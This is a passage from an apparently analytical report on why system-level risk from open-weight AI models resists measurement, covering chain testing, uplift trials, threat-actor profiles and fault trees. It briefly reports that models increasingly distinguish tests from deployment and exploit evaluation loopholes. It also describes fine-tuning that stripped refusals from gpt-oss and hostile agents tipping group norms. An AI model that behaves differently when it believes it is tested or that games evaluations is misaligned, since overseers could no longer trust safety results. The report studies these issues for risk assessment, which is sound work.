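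Tse and colleagues left systemic risks out of their framework because they lacked evidence that open release worsens them, and they promise to add these risks if such evidence appears. The exclusion is hard to interpret because "systemic risk" has several meanings. Bengio and colleagues, for example, use the heading for effects on jobs and human autonomy, which are not interaction effects in the sense used here. Hardly anyone has looked for the missing evidence, so its absence is also weak reassurance.

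The framework itself contains much of the opposing case. Besides the developer's loss of visibility, Tse and colleagues mention that changes in where and how people deploy a model become harder to track, that failures could cascade if a modified version ends up in a critical system, and that community fine-tuning can introduce unpredictable behaviour. A company that hosts a million agents could notice if they all began behaving oddly. If the same agents ran on thousands of private machines, each owner might see too few of them to notice the pattern.

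Correcting a group's behavior requires control over its agents as well as the ability to see the problem. In the worked example, someone who could fix the position of about 11 agents for every 100 others could pull the group back to A. The provider of a closed model can change the instructions of all its agents if it notices the problem. With an open model, owners who don't know one another would have to act together.

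These effects may be a greater concern with a single provider than with open models, because all the experiments used identical agents, and a provider with millions of customers comes closer to that condition than a varied collection of open models and derivatives does. If Qwen agents drift towards "her" and Llama agents towards "his", a mixed group may settle more slowly or not at all, although models that share a base may be less varied than they look. Hostile agents are also a weaker argument against openness than they first appear, because the committed minorities in the naming game repeated one letter regardless of what happened, which a few lines of ordinary code could do. Open models would help an attacker more if the hostile agents had to argue persuasively or pass for ordinary users.

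On present evidence, open release probably does more to make interaction effects hard to detect and stop than to make them frequent. One study that could test this would repeat the naming and opinion games with mixed populations of original models, fine-tuned derivatives and closed models. If mixed groups were harder to tip, the variety that open release brings would be a benefit.

The other would compare agents in real use. When a developer publishes the weights of a model it previously offered only through an API, researchers could compare its agents' behaviour before and after. The developer's logs would be misleading, because incidents would seem to become rarer as users moved to copies the developer cannot observe. Marketplaces, forums and other sites where agents meet would have better records, though they would need a reliable way to tell which model each agent runs on. If, for the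 same amount of interaction, incidents among self-hosted agents were no more frequent, no larger and no longer-lasting, Tse and colleagues would have good grounds for their exclusion. If incidents were equally frequent but lasted longer, the likely cause would be the loss of visibility and control.

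## Why risk at the level of the whole system resists measurement

To compare agents before and after a release, researchers need to know how many agents are running and how often they cause harm. Nobody has complete records of either for open-weight models. This is one of several obstacles to measuring system-level risk. Enough money, time and computing power would remove some of them, but others are impossible to remove even in principle, so an assessor has to ask a narrower question instead.

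### The number of combinations

Suppose a pool contains 50 models and an assessor wants to test every chain of up to three links. Order matters, and the same model can appear more than once. There are 50 chains with one link, 50² = 2,500 with two and 50³ = 125,000 with three, for a total of 127,550. If each model comes in ten variants, such as fine-tunes and compressed copies, the pool grows to 500 models and the number of chains to about 125 million.

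If testing each chain cost $100, an invented price, the shorter list would cost $12.8 million to test and the longer one $12.5 billion. A 51st model would add 7,753 chains to the shorter list, so the work would grow as new models were released during testing. These counts also leave out branching arrangements, software tools and people who do some of the steps themselves.

Nearly all of these tests would be unnecessary. An actor with two models never needs the second if the first is at least as good at every step, costs no more and refuses no more often. If only five of the 50 models were worth using for anything, there would be 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 chains to test. But the assessor has to know which five, and overall scores are a poor guide. In the earlier three-step example, the model that scored highest on its own added nothing to a pool that held the other two.

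The same problem arises within a single model. Casper and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, and that safeguards which withstand some attacks fail against others. Researchers don't yet know in general which of these variations a test has to include.

For a fixed list of models and tasks, the number of combinations makes testing expensive, but methods for reducing the number of tests already exist. These methods can miss a dangerous chain if they are based on a wrong guess about which models matter.

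### What mathematics rules out

There is a stricter limit on certainty, because no algorithm can correctly sort all possible agents into safe and unsafe. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, treat an agent as a language model that can call programs on a computer, and count it as unsafe if it ever calls a dangerous one. Suppose an agent calls a harmless program and, only if that program finishes, calls a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is unsafe means predicting whether the harmless program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

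The proof assumes unlimited memory or running time. Real machines are finite, and Franco and Gershenson accept that their safety is decidable in principle. A tester could run the agent until it did something dangerous, stopped or returned to an earlier state. However, this could take absurdly long. If the agent's memory has L entries and each can take V values, a tester who sees only the agent's choices may have to check

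V^L + L − 1

situations. With ten values and 20 entries, that is more than 10²⁰ situations, or about 3,200 years of work at a billion checks per second. Reading the agent's code doesn't make the problem tractable in general either, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

These results concern the worst case, such as an agent that behaves dangerously in only one of all possible situations. They rule out a practical method for certifying every agent, but they don't show that the agents people build are that hard to assess. Ordinary safety testing has never offered certainty either.

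Franco and Gershenson also discuss looser definitions. One counts an agent as safe enough if, on the inputs it is likely to receive, the probability of a dangerous request within a set number of steps is below some limit. They warn that this definition is useless against a malicious user, who picks the inputs deliberately. It also requires knowing which inputs are likely, and that information is mostly missing for open-weight models.

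*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a much simpler proof that applies directly to combinations. In its example, one agent has one ability, a second agent has another, and a forbidden result requires both. Each agent can therefore be correctly judged safe on its own even though the pair is unsafe. The example is deliberately minimal, and Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematical observation is old.

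Improving the two separate verdicts cannot close this gap, even in principle, but testers can publish more than a verdict. If each tester listed what its agent could do, someone could find the problem without running another test, as long as they already knew that the two abilities were dangerous together.

### Where the system ends

Every measurement of risk needs a boundary that defines which parts of the system it covers. Suppose a clinic's chatbot suggests a dangerous dose in one answer out of 1,000. A filter catches half of these mistakes, and a pharmacist catches nine in ten of the rest. The risk is then 1 in 1,000 for the model, 1 in 2,000 for the model with its filter, and 1 in 20,000 for the clinic. All three figures are correct, but quoting one without its boundary could mislead people by a factor of 20.

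Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that a system's boundary depends on who is looking at it. A content-moderation service may look like a complete application to an outside auditor. A developer who builds it into a product sees a single component. The company that runs it sees a model, filters, queues for human review and layers of customisation.

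They call the process by which such components affect one another a "cascade". In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. An open-weight model then writes a response to the supposed crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. A test of the open-weight model alone would probably find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to its input.

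Neumann and Singh give several reasons why audits miss cascades. One is non-modularity, which means that components can't be cleanly separated because combining them changes what they do. They borrow a comparison with soup, where a cook can't take out a single ingredient to find out what tastes off, as they could with a salad. Testing the whole application partly solves this problem because it shows the outcome, but the auditor may not learn which interaction caused it or whether the same fault would occur in another product.

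System-wide risk is also hard to measure because each company usually sees only the components it manages. Open weights let anyone inspect the model, but the software around it and the services it depends on may remain hidden. The obstacle is largely cost and permission, since contracts or laws could require companies to share records.

The configuration can also change while the system is running. The result of a moderation check may determine which service acts next, and an agent may find and choose a new tool during a task. An auditor can test many likely configurations, but some that people will use next month don't exist yet.

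The paper is a conceptual argument, and its chatbot example is invented. The argument is good evidence that component tests can miss something, but not of how much they miss, because Neumann and Singh do not estimate how often cascades cause harm or how much of the total risk cascades account for.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the stronger claim that most questions about a model's safety have no answer until someone specifies the context. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the page it links to, which isn't in the model's input. A model that reliably refused to help with phishing would therefore have to refuse to write emails.

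They make a similar point about biological weapons, where the hard part is obtaining materials and equipment and doing the laboratory work. They credit an early OpenAI study with comparing a language model against the internet, which previous studies had not done, but object that it measured only access to information. They think the important question was whether AI could help someone with the materials, equipment and laboratory work.

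Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mainly to misuse and allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and that deciding where to intervene takes case-by-case judgement. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also consider testing and aligning models useful.

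The reply is about where to put safeguards, not how to measure risk. Filtering a model's training data may be worthwhile even though nobody can calculate how much it lowers system-level risk without knowing who uses the model and what else they have.

No experiment can reveal the correct boundary, so the choice depends on what the assessor wants to decide. A health regulator can reasonably draw the boundary around the clinic, but a developer about to publish weights can't count on a pharmacist it doesn't know about. Assessors can deal with this by stating the boundary and keeping it the same when they compare risk at two dates.

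Who chooses the boundary also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers have little reason to build the most powerful attack system they can around their own model. They might discover a danger that they could not fix inside the model, and would then have to admit that they released the model knowing about it. This is a good argument for having outsiders do such tests, although Narayanan and Kapoor warn that funding can bias outsiders too.

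### Downloads and uses

Once the assessor has settled the system's boundary, the simplest measure of risk inside it is the number of harmful incidents divided by the number of uses. For open-weight models, both numbers are uncertain.

Download counts, such as the 3 million a month for gpt-oss-120b, are often the best public measure of how much an open-weight model is used. But a hosting company can download a model once and serve a million customers, a student may download it and never open it, and an automated system may fetch the same files every time it restarts. Suppose investigators know of 20 incidents involving a model. The same download count could reflect a million uses, which gives an incident rate of 1 in 50,000, or a billion uses, which gives a rate of 1 in 50 million.

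The number of incidents is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues report that AI use in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. A victim may report a fraud without knowing that a model was involved, let alone which one.

Missing records hide benefits as well as harms. A clinic that saves hours of paperwork with a private copy of a model leaves as little trace as a fraudster who uses one. Casper and colleagues note that poor information about how people use open models makes it harder to weigh harms against benefits and to find good places to intervene. An assessor who counted only published incidents would probably misjudge the balance, though it is hard to say in which direction.

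Measurement is only somewhat easier with closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that spotting misuse afterwards is far easier than having a model judge each request, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests from one account. But in 2024 they also complained that developers published too little to show how well their monitoring worked. The threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since then help, but they cover only selected cases.

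Part of this problem cannot be solved even in principle, because past use that left no record cannot be recovered. Future use is easier to study, for instance through surveys, reports from hosting companies and provenance tools, which help identify where a model came from. None of these methods will cover everyone, because many organisations run models locally for privacy and people with criminal plans are unlikely to answer surveys. Ordinary use is therefore much easier to estimate than malicious use.

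### Dividing the risk between models

Even better records would not settle how much risk each model added, because the answer can depend on which model was released first. Suppose the yearly risk of some disaster is 1 percent with neither of two models, 1 percent with either one alone, and 5 percent with both. If model A comes out in March and model B in June, A's marginal risk is zero and B's is 4 percentage points. If B had come out first, these figures would be reversed, even though the models and the final risk would be the same.

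The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, is a way to remove the effect of order. He devised it in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members. To apply it here, imagine every order in which the models could have appeared, work out what each model adds in each order, and take the average:

share of A = average over all orders of [R(earlier models with A) − R(earlier models)].

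Two models can be added in two orders. A adds 0 points in one order and 4 in the other, so its share is the average, 2 points. B's share is also 2 points.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, and a member that never adds anything gets nothing. Finally, if two totals are added together, each member's shares in them are added too. These are reasonable conditions for an accounting rule, but none of them concerns blame.

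The calculation requires the risk for every possible subset of the models, and 50 models have about 1.1 million billion subsets. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which models could be added makes this manageable. But the risk of each sampled pool still has to be known, and most of these pools never existed, such as today's pool without a model that came out three years ago.

The shares also depend on the list of participants. They would change if another developer published model C, which does exactly what B does, or if the assessor counted the attacker as a participant because the extra risk requires A, B and someone willing to misuse them.

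| Participants | A's share | B's share | C's share | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 2.00 | – | – |
| A, B and C | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – |
| A, B and the attacker | 1.33 | 1.33 | – | 1.33 |

Each row adds up to 4 points, allowing for rounding. When C appears, A's share rises by a third although its developer has done nothing, and B's falls by two-thirds because someone copied it. If the same company publishes B and C, its combined share drops from 2 points to 1.33. This has some logic, since A's ability is now harder to replace than B's, but few people would accept that a company becomes less responsible by publishing a second copy of a dangerous model.

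Responsibility depends on facts that the Shapley value ignores, such as what each developer knew and could have prevented. Suppose A's developer published before anyone had imagined B, and B's developer then published knowing that the two models were dangerous together. A court would probably care about that order, but the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good understanding of how to allocate liability for misuse. They mention a principle from law and economics that places the duty on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. As a modest start, they would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This avoids calculating shares of liability, but it does not cover people who run a model on their own machines.

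Dividing a known risk is simple arithmetic once people agree on a rule. Choosing the rule is a value judgement, so more data will not settle it. An assessor can avoid the dispute by reporting the risk for all four pools and letting others decide how to assign blame. That would improve on reporting one marginal figure, which depends on the order of release.

### Events too rare to count

The 1 and 5 percent in that example would be very hard to measure. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials and see no incident. If the true rate per trial is p, the probability of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one for which

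(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 300 trials without an incident, testers can be 95 percent confident that its incident rate is below about 1 percent. An agent that causes an incident in one of every hundred runs would pass such a test about one time in 20. Testers need about 30,000 clean trials to lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to lower it to 1 in a million.

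Small differences are even harder to detect. The example of ten releases began with a rise in risk from 1 percent to 1.08 percent. Testers would need around 250,000 trials with each pool to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers use 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt always produces the same outcome, they effectively have 30 trials, and the limit rises from 1 percent to almost 10 percent. And the trials have to resemble real use. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Clean trials are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test.

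A laboratory with enough computers can measure rare events in an agent's behavior by running 30,000 trials, but nobody can run 30,000 trials of the world to measure the yearly probability of a disaster. If that probability is 1 percent, a decade will pass without the disaster 90 percent of the time. If it is 5 percent, a decade will still pass without one 60 percent of the time, so ten quiet years do little to distinguish between the two rates. Ruling out a rate of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence would take 299 quiet years.

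Those years would also have to be alike. The calculation assumes that every observation comes from the same process, and a new release can change the process. Suppose 250 of 300 clean trials took place before a complementary model came out. Only the last 50 are direct evidence about the present pool, and based on those alone, the rate could still be almost 6 percent. The older observations still have some value, because they put a limit on what people could do with the earlier pool, and those people may be slow to adopt the new model. But an assessor who uses them as evidence about today needs a separate argument that the release made little difference.

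Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society vulnerable if they wait for conclusive data. When disasters are rare and the pool of models keeps changing, waiting may not produce conclusive data, because by the time enough data have been collected, they will describe a pool that is out of date.

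The best reply is to study the parts of a disaster that are more common than the disaster itself. If an attack requires five independent steps and each succeeds one time in ten, the whole attack succeeds one time in 100,000. Testers can measure a rate of one in ten with a few hundred trials. Some published risk models already break scenarios into parts this way. But the resulting estimate depends on assumptions about which steps are required and how they are correlated, and testers cannot easily check it against the disaster itself.

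### Tests that go out of date

A test result that was correct when measured can be misleading six months later. In the three-step example, model B's success rate of 5 percent would have been a fair guide to the risk only until another developer released model A, which raised the rate to 73 percent without changing model B.

How long a test stays valid depends on how often complementary models appear. Nobody seems to have estimated the chance that a new release will complement the tested model in a dangerous way. If that chance were 5 percent per release, the probability that the test is still valid after 16 releases would be 0.95¹⁶, or 44 percent. If it were 0.5 percent, the probability would be 92 percent.

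Test results can also become outdated without a new release. People may discover a better way to fine-tune the model or give it new tools. Defences may also improve, in which case the old test overstates the danger. This problem differs from a moving baseline because it also affects tests whose baseline was good.

Nobody can test a model in combination with one that doesn't exist yet. Tests can be repeated as new models are released, but the cost grows quickly. If each earlier model is retested with every new release, 50 releases require 1,225 repeat tests. It is also unclear who should pay. The developer of the older model may have moved on to other work, and the developer of the newer one may not know that the older one matters. If the older model is open-weight, a bad result would come too late to withdraw it.

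An assessor can keep a result useful for longer by writing down what it depends on. For example, the assessor might write that the model is low-risk because it fails at a particular step and no available model can do that step. Anyone could then recognise when a new model's release undermines the conclusion. In sensitive fields, though, publishing the missing step could help an attacker look for it, so some of these conditions would have to stay confidential.

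### What nobody can know and what nobody has measured

Some of these gaps in knowledge will remain. No practical method will certify every possible agent, no study will recover what people did last year with copies that left no record, and nobody can test next year's models today. No fact settles which boundary or which rule for dividing risk is correct either, so waiting for researchers to find one would be a mistake.

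The yearly probability of a rare disaster is harder to measure. People can estimate it from its parts and revise the estimate as they learn more, but they probably can't measure it directly while the pool of models keeps changing. Two careful groups could reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten, and a decade without a disaster would not show which was right.

Other gaps, such as the lack of evidence on chains of open models, exist mainly because few people have tried to fill them. Ten open models form 110 chains of one or two models. With 300 attempts at each, researchers would have 33,000 outputs to check, somewhat less than three times the number that Jones and colleagues had in their coding test. Checking them would be expensive if experts had to read them all, but affordable for tasks that a computer can mark.

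Researchers could also measure how quickly safety evaluations go out of date. They could retest models that passed in 2025, with models released since then as possible partners, and count how many results change. This would replace the invented 5 percent with a measured figure. To learn how downloads relate to use, they could ask a random sample of downloaders how often, if ever, they ran the model. The answers could narrow a thousandfold uncertainty about ordinary use, though they would reveal little about use by criminals.

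## Assessing combinations before a release

The best time to test a model together with others is before the developer publishes the weights, when it can still act on a bad result. Several methods can do part of this work, but they all depend on which actor the assessor assumes, because the same release can add a lot to one actor's capabilities and almost nothing to another's.

### Describing the actor

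Suppose the best existing model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts and a new model in 8 percent. If attempts are independent, an actor who makes five attempts has a 23 percent chance of at least one success with the old model and a 34 percent chance with the new one, so the release adds about 11 percentage points. An actor who makes 100 attempts already has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success with the old model, so the release adds only 0.6 points. Two laboratories could test the same model competently and report marginal risks that differ by a factor of 20 because one assumed five attempts and the other assumed 100.

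*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers write a profile of the threat actor before testing, much as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial. The profile places the actor in a tier on each of six attributes.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing apps | Extends what the field thought possible |
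| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | Institution of 100 or more people |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. Nobody could test them all, so an assessor would have to choose a few and justify the choice. But readers would know which actor a result was about and could see when two results were not comparable.

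Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found little consistency in how they described potential attackers. Magic, one of the more specific, described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and at least three described no attacker. Most of the descriptions came from developers of closed models. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published few such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

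To test combinations, the profile must also include the actor's model pool on a stated date. The six attributes partly determine this pool. For example, someone with $1,000 cannot buy the hardware to run Kimi K3 but can rent access to it. The technical tier is a poor guide to the pool, though, because a person who can only write prompts can still use a model that an expert has modified.

### Testing each model on each step

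Testing every possible chain of models is impractical, but an assessor can test the links. In step-by-model testing, the assessor divides a threat scenario into steps and prepares a standard starting point for each, so that a model can attempt step 3 even if it would have failed step 2. Every model then attempts every step. With 50 models and three steps, this takes 150 tests, compared with 125,000 to test every three-link chain. Adding a 51st model takes three more tests, compared with 7,651 more if every chain were tested.

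The output is a table of success rates with a row for each model and a column for each step. Multiplying the highest rates from each column gives an estimate of the best chain's success rate. In the earlier three-step example with models A and B, six measurements would have been enough to estimate how well the two work together. The table also shows where the pool is weakest. If no model succeeds at step 2 more than 2 percent of the time, a new model that is good at step 2 would matter far more than one that is good at every other step.

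*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) came close to providing a table of how well each model performs each step in its assessment of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The researchers tested gpt-oss and three other open models on four biology benchmarks, and they describe most of their evaluations as harmless stand-ins for steps where an attacker would probably get stuck. Their fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched or beat the best of the other open models on all four benchmarks. If each benchmark is treated as a step, these results give little reason to expect that combining the models would work better than using the fine-tuned gpt-oss alone. However, the researchers did not calculate the effect of combining models, and the four benchmarks may not match the steps of any real scenario.

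The method fails when one step's output changes the difficulty of the next. Suppose either model A or model B can do step 1, and model C does step 2. A usually completes step 1 and B does so less often, but A's output is disorganised and hard for C to use, while B's is clear.

| Step 1 done by | Success at step 1 | C's success from the standard input | C's success from the real output | Predicted for the chain | True for the chain |
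|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The assessor would predict a 72 percent success rate for the chain of A and C. That chain actually succeeds 27 percent of the time, and the best available chain, B and C, succeeds 56 percent of the time. If A's output instead raised C's success rate to 95 percent, the chain of A and C would succeed 86 percent of the time and the assessor would have underestimated it.

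One solution is to test each model on the real outputs of every model at the previous step. For 50 models and three steps, this takes 50 tests for the first step and 2,500 for each of the others, or 5,050 in total. These tests are enough if a step's difficulty depends only on which model did the previous step. If it depends on the whole history, the assessor has to test all 125,000 chains. Another solution needs fewer tests. The assessor takes the five best models at each step and runs all 125 chains they can form, which brings the total to 275 tests. This would correct the prediction for A and C, but it would miss B if five other models had scored higher at step 1.

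Neither repair helps if the assessor has chosen the wrong steps. An actor may find a route that skips one of them or do the hardest one without using a model.

### Red-teaming with a whole pool

In red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and look for ways to make a system do harm, which can uncover routes that the assessor did not think of. Red-teaming usually tests one developer's model, as in Zhang's examples from the documentation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5. To test a pool of models, the assessor would give a team every model that the profiled actor could use, a fixed budget and deadline, and a harmless task about as difficult as the harmful one. A second, comparable team would get the same pool plus the new model. One team can't do both parts, because it would have learned the task by the time it got the new model.

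The output is a list of combinations that worked, with the time and money each one took. Jones and colleagues automated the same idea, using strategies they had fixed in advance. People can change their strategy halfway through, so they may find divisions of labour that a program would not.

If a team finds a combination that works, it has proved that the combination works, at least for a team of that quality, but if it finds none, it has shown only that it did not find one in the time it had. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, made the general point to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, saying that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

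Red-teaming is also a poor way to measure how much a new model adds. If a team with the new model finishes in six days and a team without it takes nine, the cause could be the model or one gifted team member. Another, practical obstacle is that a developer may not want to feed an unreleased model's output into a competitor's API. Pool-based red-teaming is therefore probably most useful for finding steps and combinations of models that other methods can then measure.

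### Uplift trials

Comparing many people instead of two teams reduces the influence of any one person's talent. In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign participants to groups with different access to AI, give everyone the same tasks, and compare success rates. To measure a release's marginal effect, they would give one group the existing pool of models and the other the same pool plus the new model.

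Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with about half of this design. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could use the internet and all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. This group could switch between models or use several at once. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

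The second group therefore had a real pool of models. Because the control group had no AI, the trial measured the cumulative effect of the whole pool against a fixed baseline and could not show what any one model added. The pool also grew during the trial, because OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model in August and the participants got access to both. That made the trial more realistic, but it would make the comparison less clear in a trial of one model's marginal effect, so researchers would have to freeze the pool on the first day.

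Cost is a greater difficulty, because a trial needs many participants to detect an effect when few people succeed. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the main sequence of tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90 percent power. The tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6 percent of the internet group and 5.2 percent of the AI group completed them. With so few successes, the trial had about 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent power to detect a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 percent, so a larger pilot study might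 have been the only way to estimate the completion rates accurately.

The effect measured in a marginal trial would usually be smaller than the effect of AI as a whole. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed with the existing pool and 12 percent with the new model added. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, some 50 times as many participants in total as Hong and colleagues had. At 156 hours per person, that comes to about 1.2 million hours of work. No developer is likely to do this before a release, and the pool would have changed by the time the trial ended.

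Researchers can learn more from each participant by recording progress as well as completion. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, which gives some information even about people who never finish. Researchers can also use shorter tasks. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with ordinary internet search. A small group is enough to detect an effect that large. However, Hong and colleagues warn that knowledge tests may overstate how much models help in a laboratory.

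Even a very large trial would show only what its participants achieved, which can be much less than the pool makes possible. Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A group of experts might have used the same pool very differently. The trial also can't show whether using several models was better than using one, because everyone in the AI group had all of them. Testing that would have required a third group limited to the best single model, and therefore more participants. And since participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project, the trial would have missed most of the difficulties of feeding one stage's results into the next.

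### Modifying the model before someone else does

In a worst-case modification test, the developer of an open-weight model modifies it as a capable attacker might, then measures the result. Wallace and colleagues call their version malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million for computing, who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one.

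OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. It then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions. The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but it still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of the four internal tests and was one point ahead on the fourth. The hacking version barely improved. None of the tested models could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both fields, and the results contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025.

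METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a confidentiality agreement and with a limit of 14 working days on anything it asked OpenAI to do. It made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. The exception was a request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore examine the scores but not how OpenAI reached its verdict from them.

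The comparison with other open models bears on marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking on their biology tests and concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do but did not advance the frontier much. They lacked the resources to fine-tune every model, so they did not fine-tune the other models.

This omission overstates the risk that a new model adds and understates the risk from models already available. Suppose the modified new model scores 60 and an unmodified rival scores 55, but the same training would have raised the rival to 62. The release appears to add 5 points when it adds none, because attackers can already reach 62. The error makes a decision about one release more cautious, but it makes an estimate of cumulative risk too low.

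Wallace and colleagues also never tested gpt-oss together with another model, although they list combining it with other language models among the things that might raise its scores. They indirectly covered the case where an attacker gets help from a closed model, as in Jones and colleagues' experiment, by using a version of o3 that doesn't refuse as an upper estimate of what the attacker could achieve. This estimate works if o3 is at least as good as gpt-oss at every step, which was nearly true here. It would fail for a pair in which each model is better than the other at some steps. A developer could test for that by training the modified model to call other models as tools and scoring their combined performance.

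METR was not asked to consider an actor with a larger budget than the study assumed. Its example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. Anyone could start from those weights instead of the original model, so the worst case may be worse when derivatives are included than for gpt-oss alone.

Wallace and colleagues recommend assessing absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases from a series of open releases could add up. Their warning is somewhat more credible because it comes from a developer whose own release had just passed a test of marginal risk.

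### Fault trees and simulated attacks

The methods described so far measure success rates on tasks. To estimate the probability of harm, an assessor also has to consider how many people would try, how often, and what would happen if they succeeded. Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries have long done this with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate the likelihood and severity of each.

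A fault tree is one of the tools for this. It starts with the unwanted outcome and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with two kinds of gate. An AND gate means that all the causes below it have to occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Suppose an outcome requires step 1 and step 2. The actor completes step 1 with probability 0.2, and has two models for step 2, which succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. If the models fail independently, at least one of them succeeds with probability

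1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37,

and the outcome has probability 0.2 × 0.37, or 0.074. A new model that succeeds at step 2 with probability 0.5 becomes another branch under the OR gate. The chance of getting past step 2 rises to 0.685 and the probability of the outcome to 0.137.

A fault tree can represent a pool of models, but the result depends on how the models' failures overlap. If the stronger models succeed in every case where the weaker ones do, the weaker ones add nothing, and the new model raises the probability of the outcome from 0.06 to 0.10. The calculation also assumes that the actor tries every model and recognises a success.

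Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that fault trees can fall short for AI because engineers must draw the branches in advance, and an AI system may find a path to failure that nobody drew. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) raises the same objection to the traditional approach as a whole. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, the assessor works through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each hazard, the assessor traces a path to harm, places its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Broad bands suit weak evidence, but they are too wide to show the effect of most single releases. A rise from 1 percent to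 1.08 percent would almost always stay in the same band, and the risk might still be in that band after several more rises of that size.

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes further towards exact numbers, with nine risk models of cyberattacks. Each estimates a yearly cost by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when one does. The chance of success comes from a list of attack steps based on a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. For one risk model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI systems with given benchmark scores would change these factors, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight, the researchers had language models simulate the experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

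The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range that an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the combined estimate is. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them mainly so that other experts could say precisely where they disagree.

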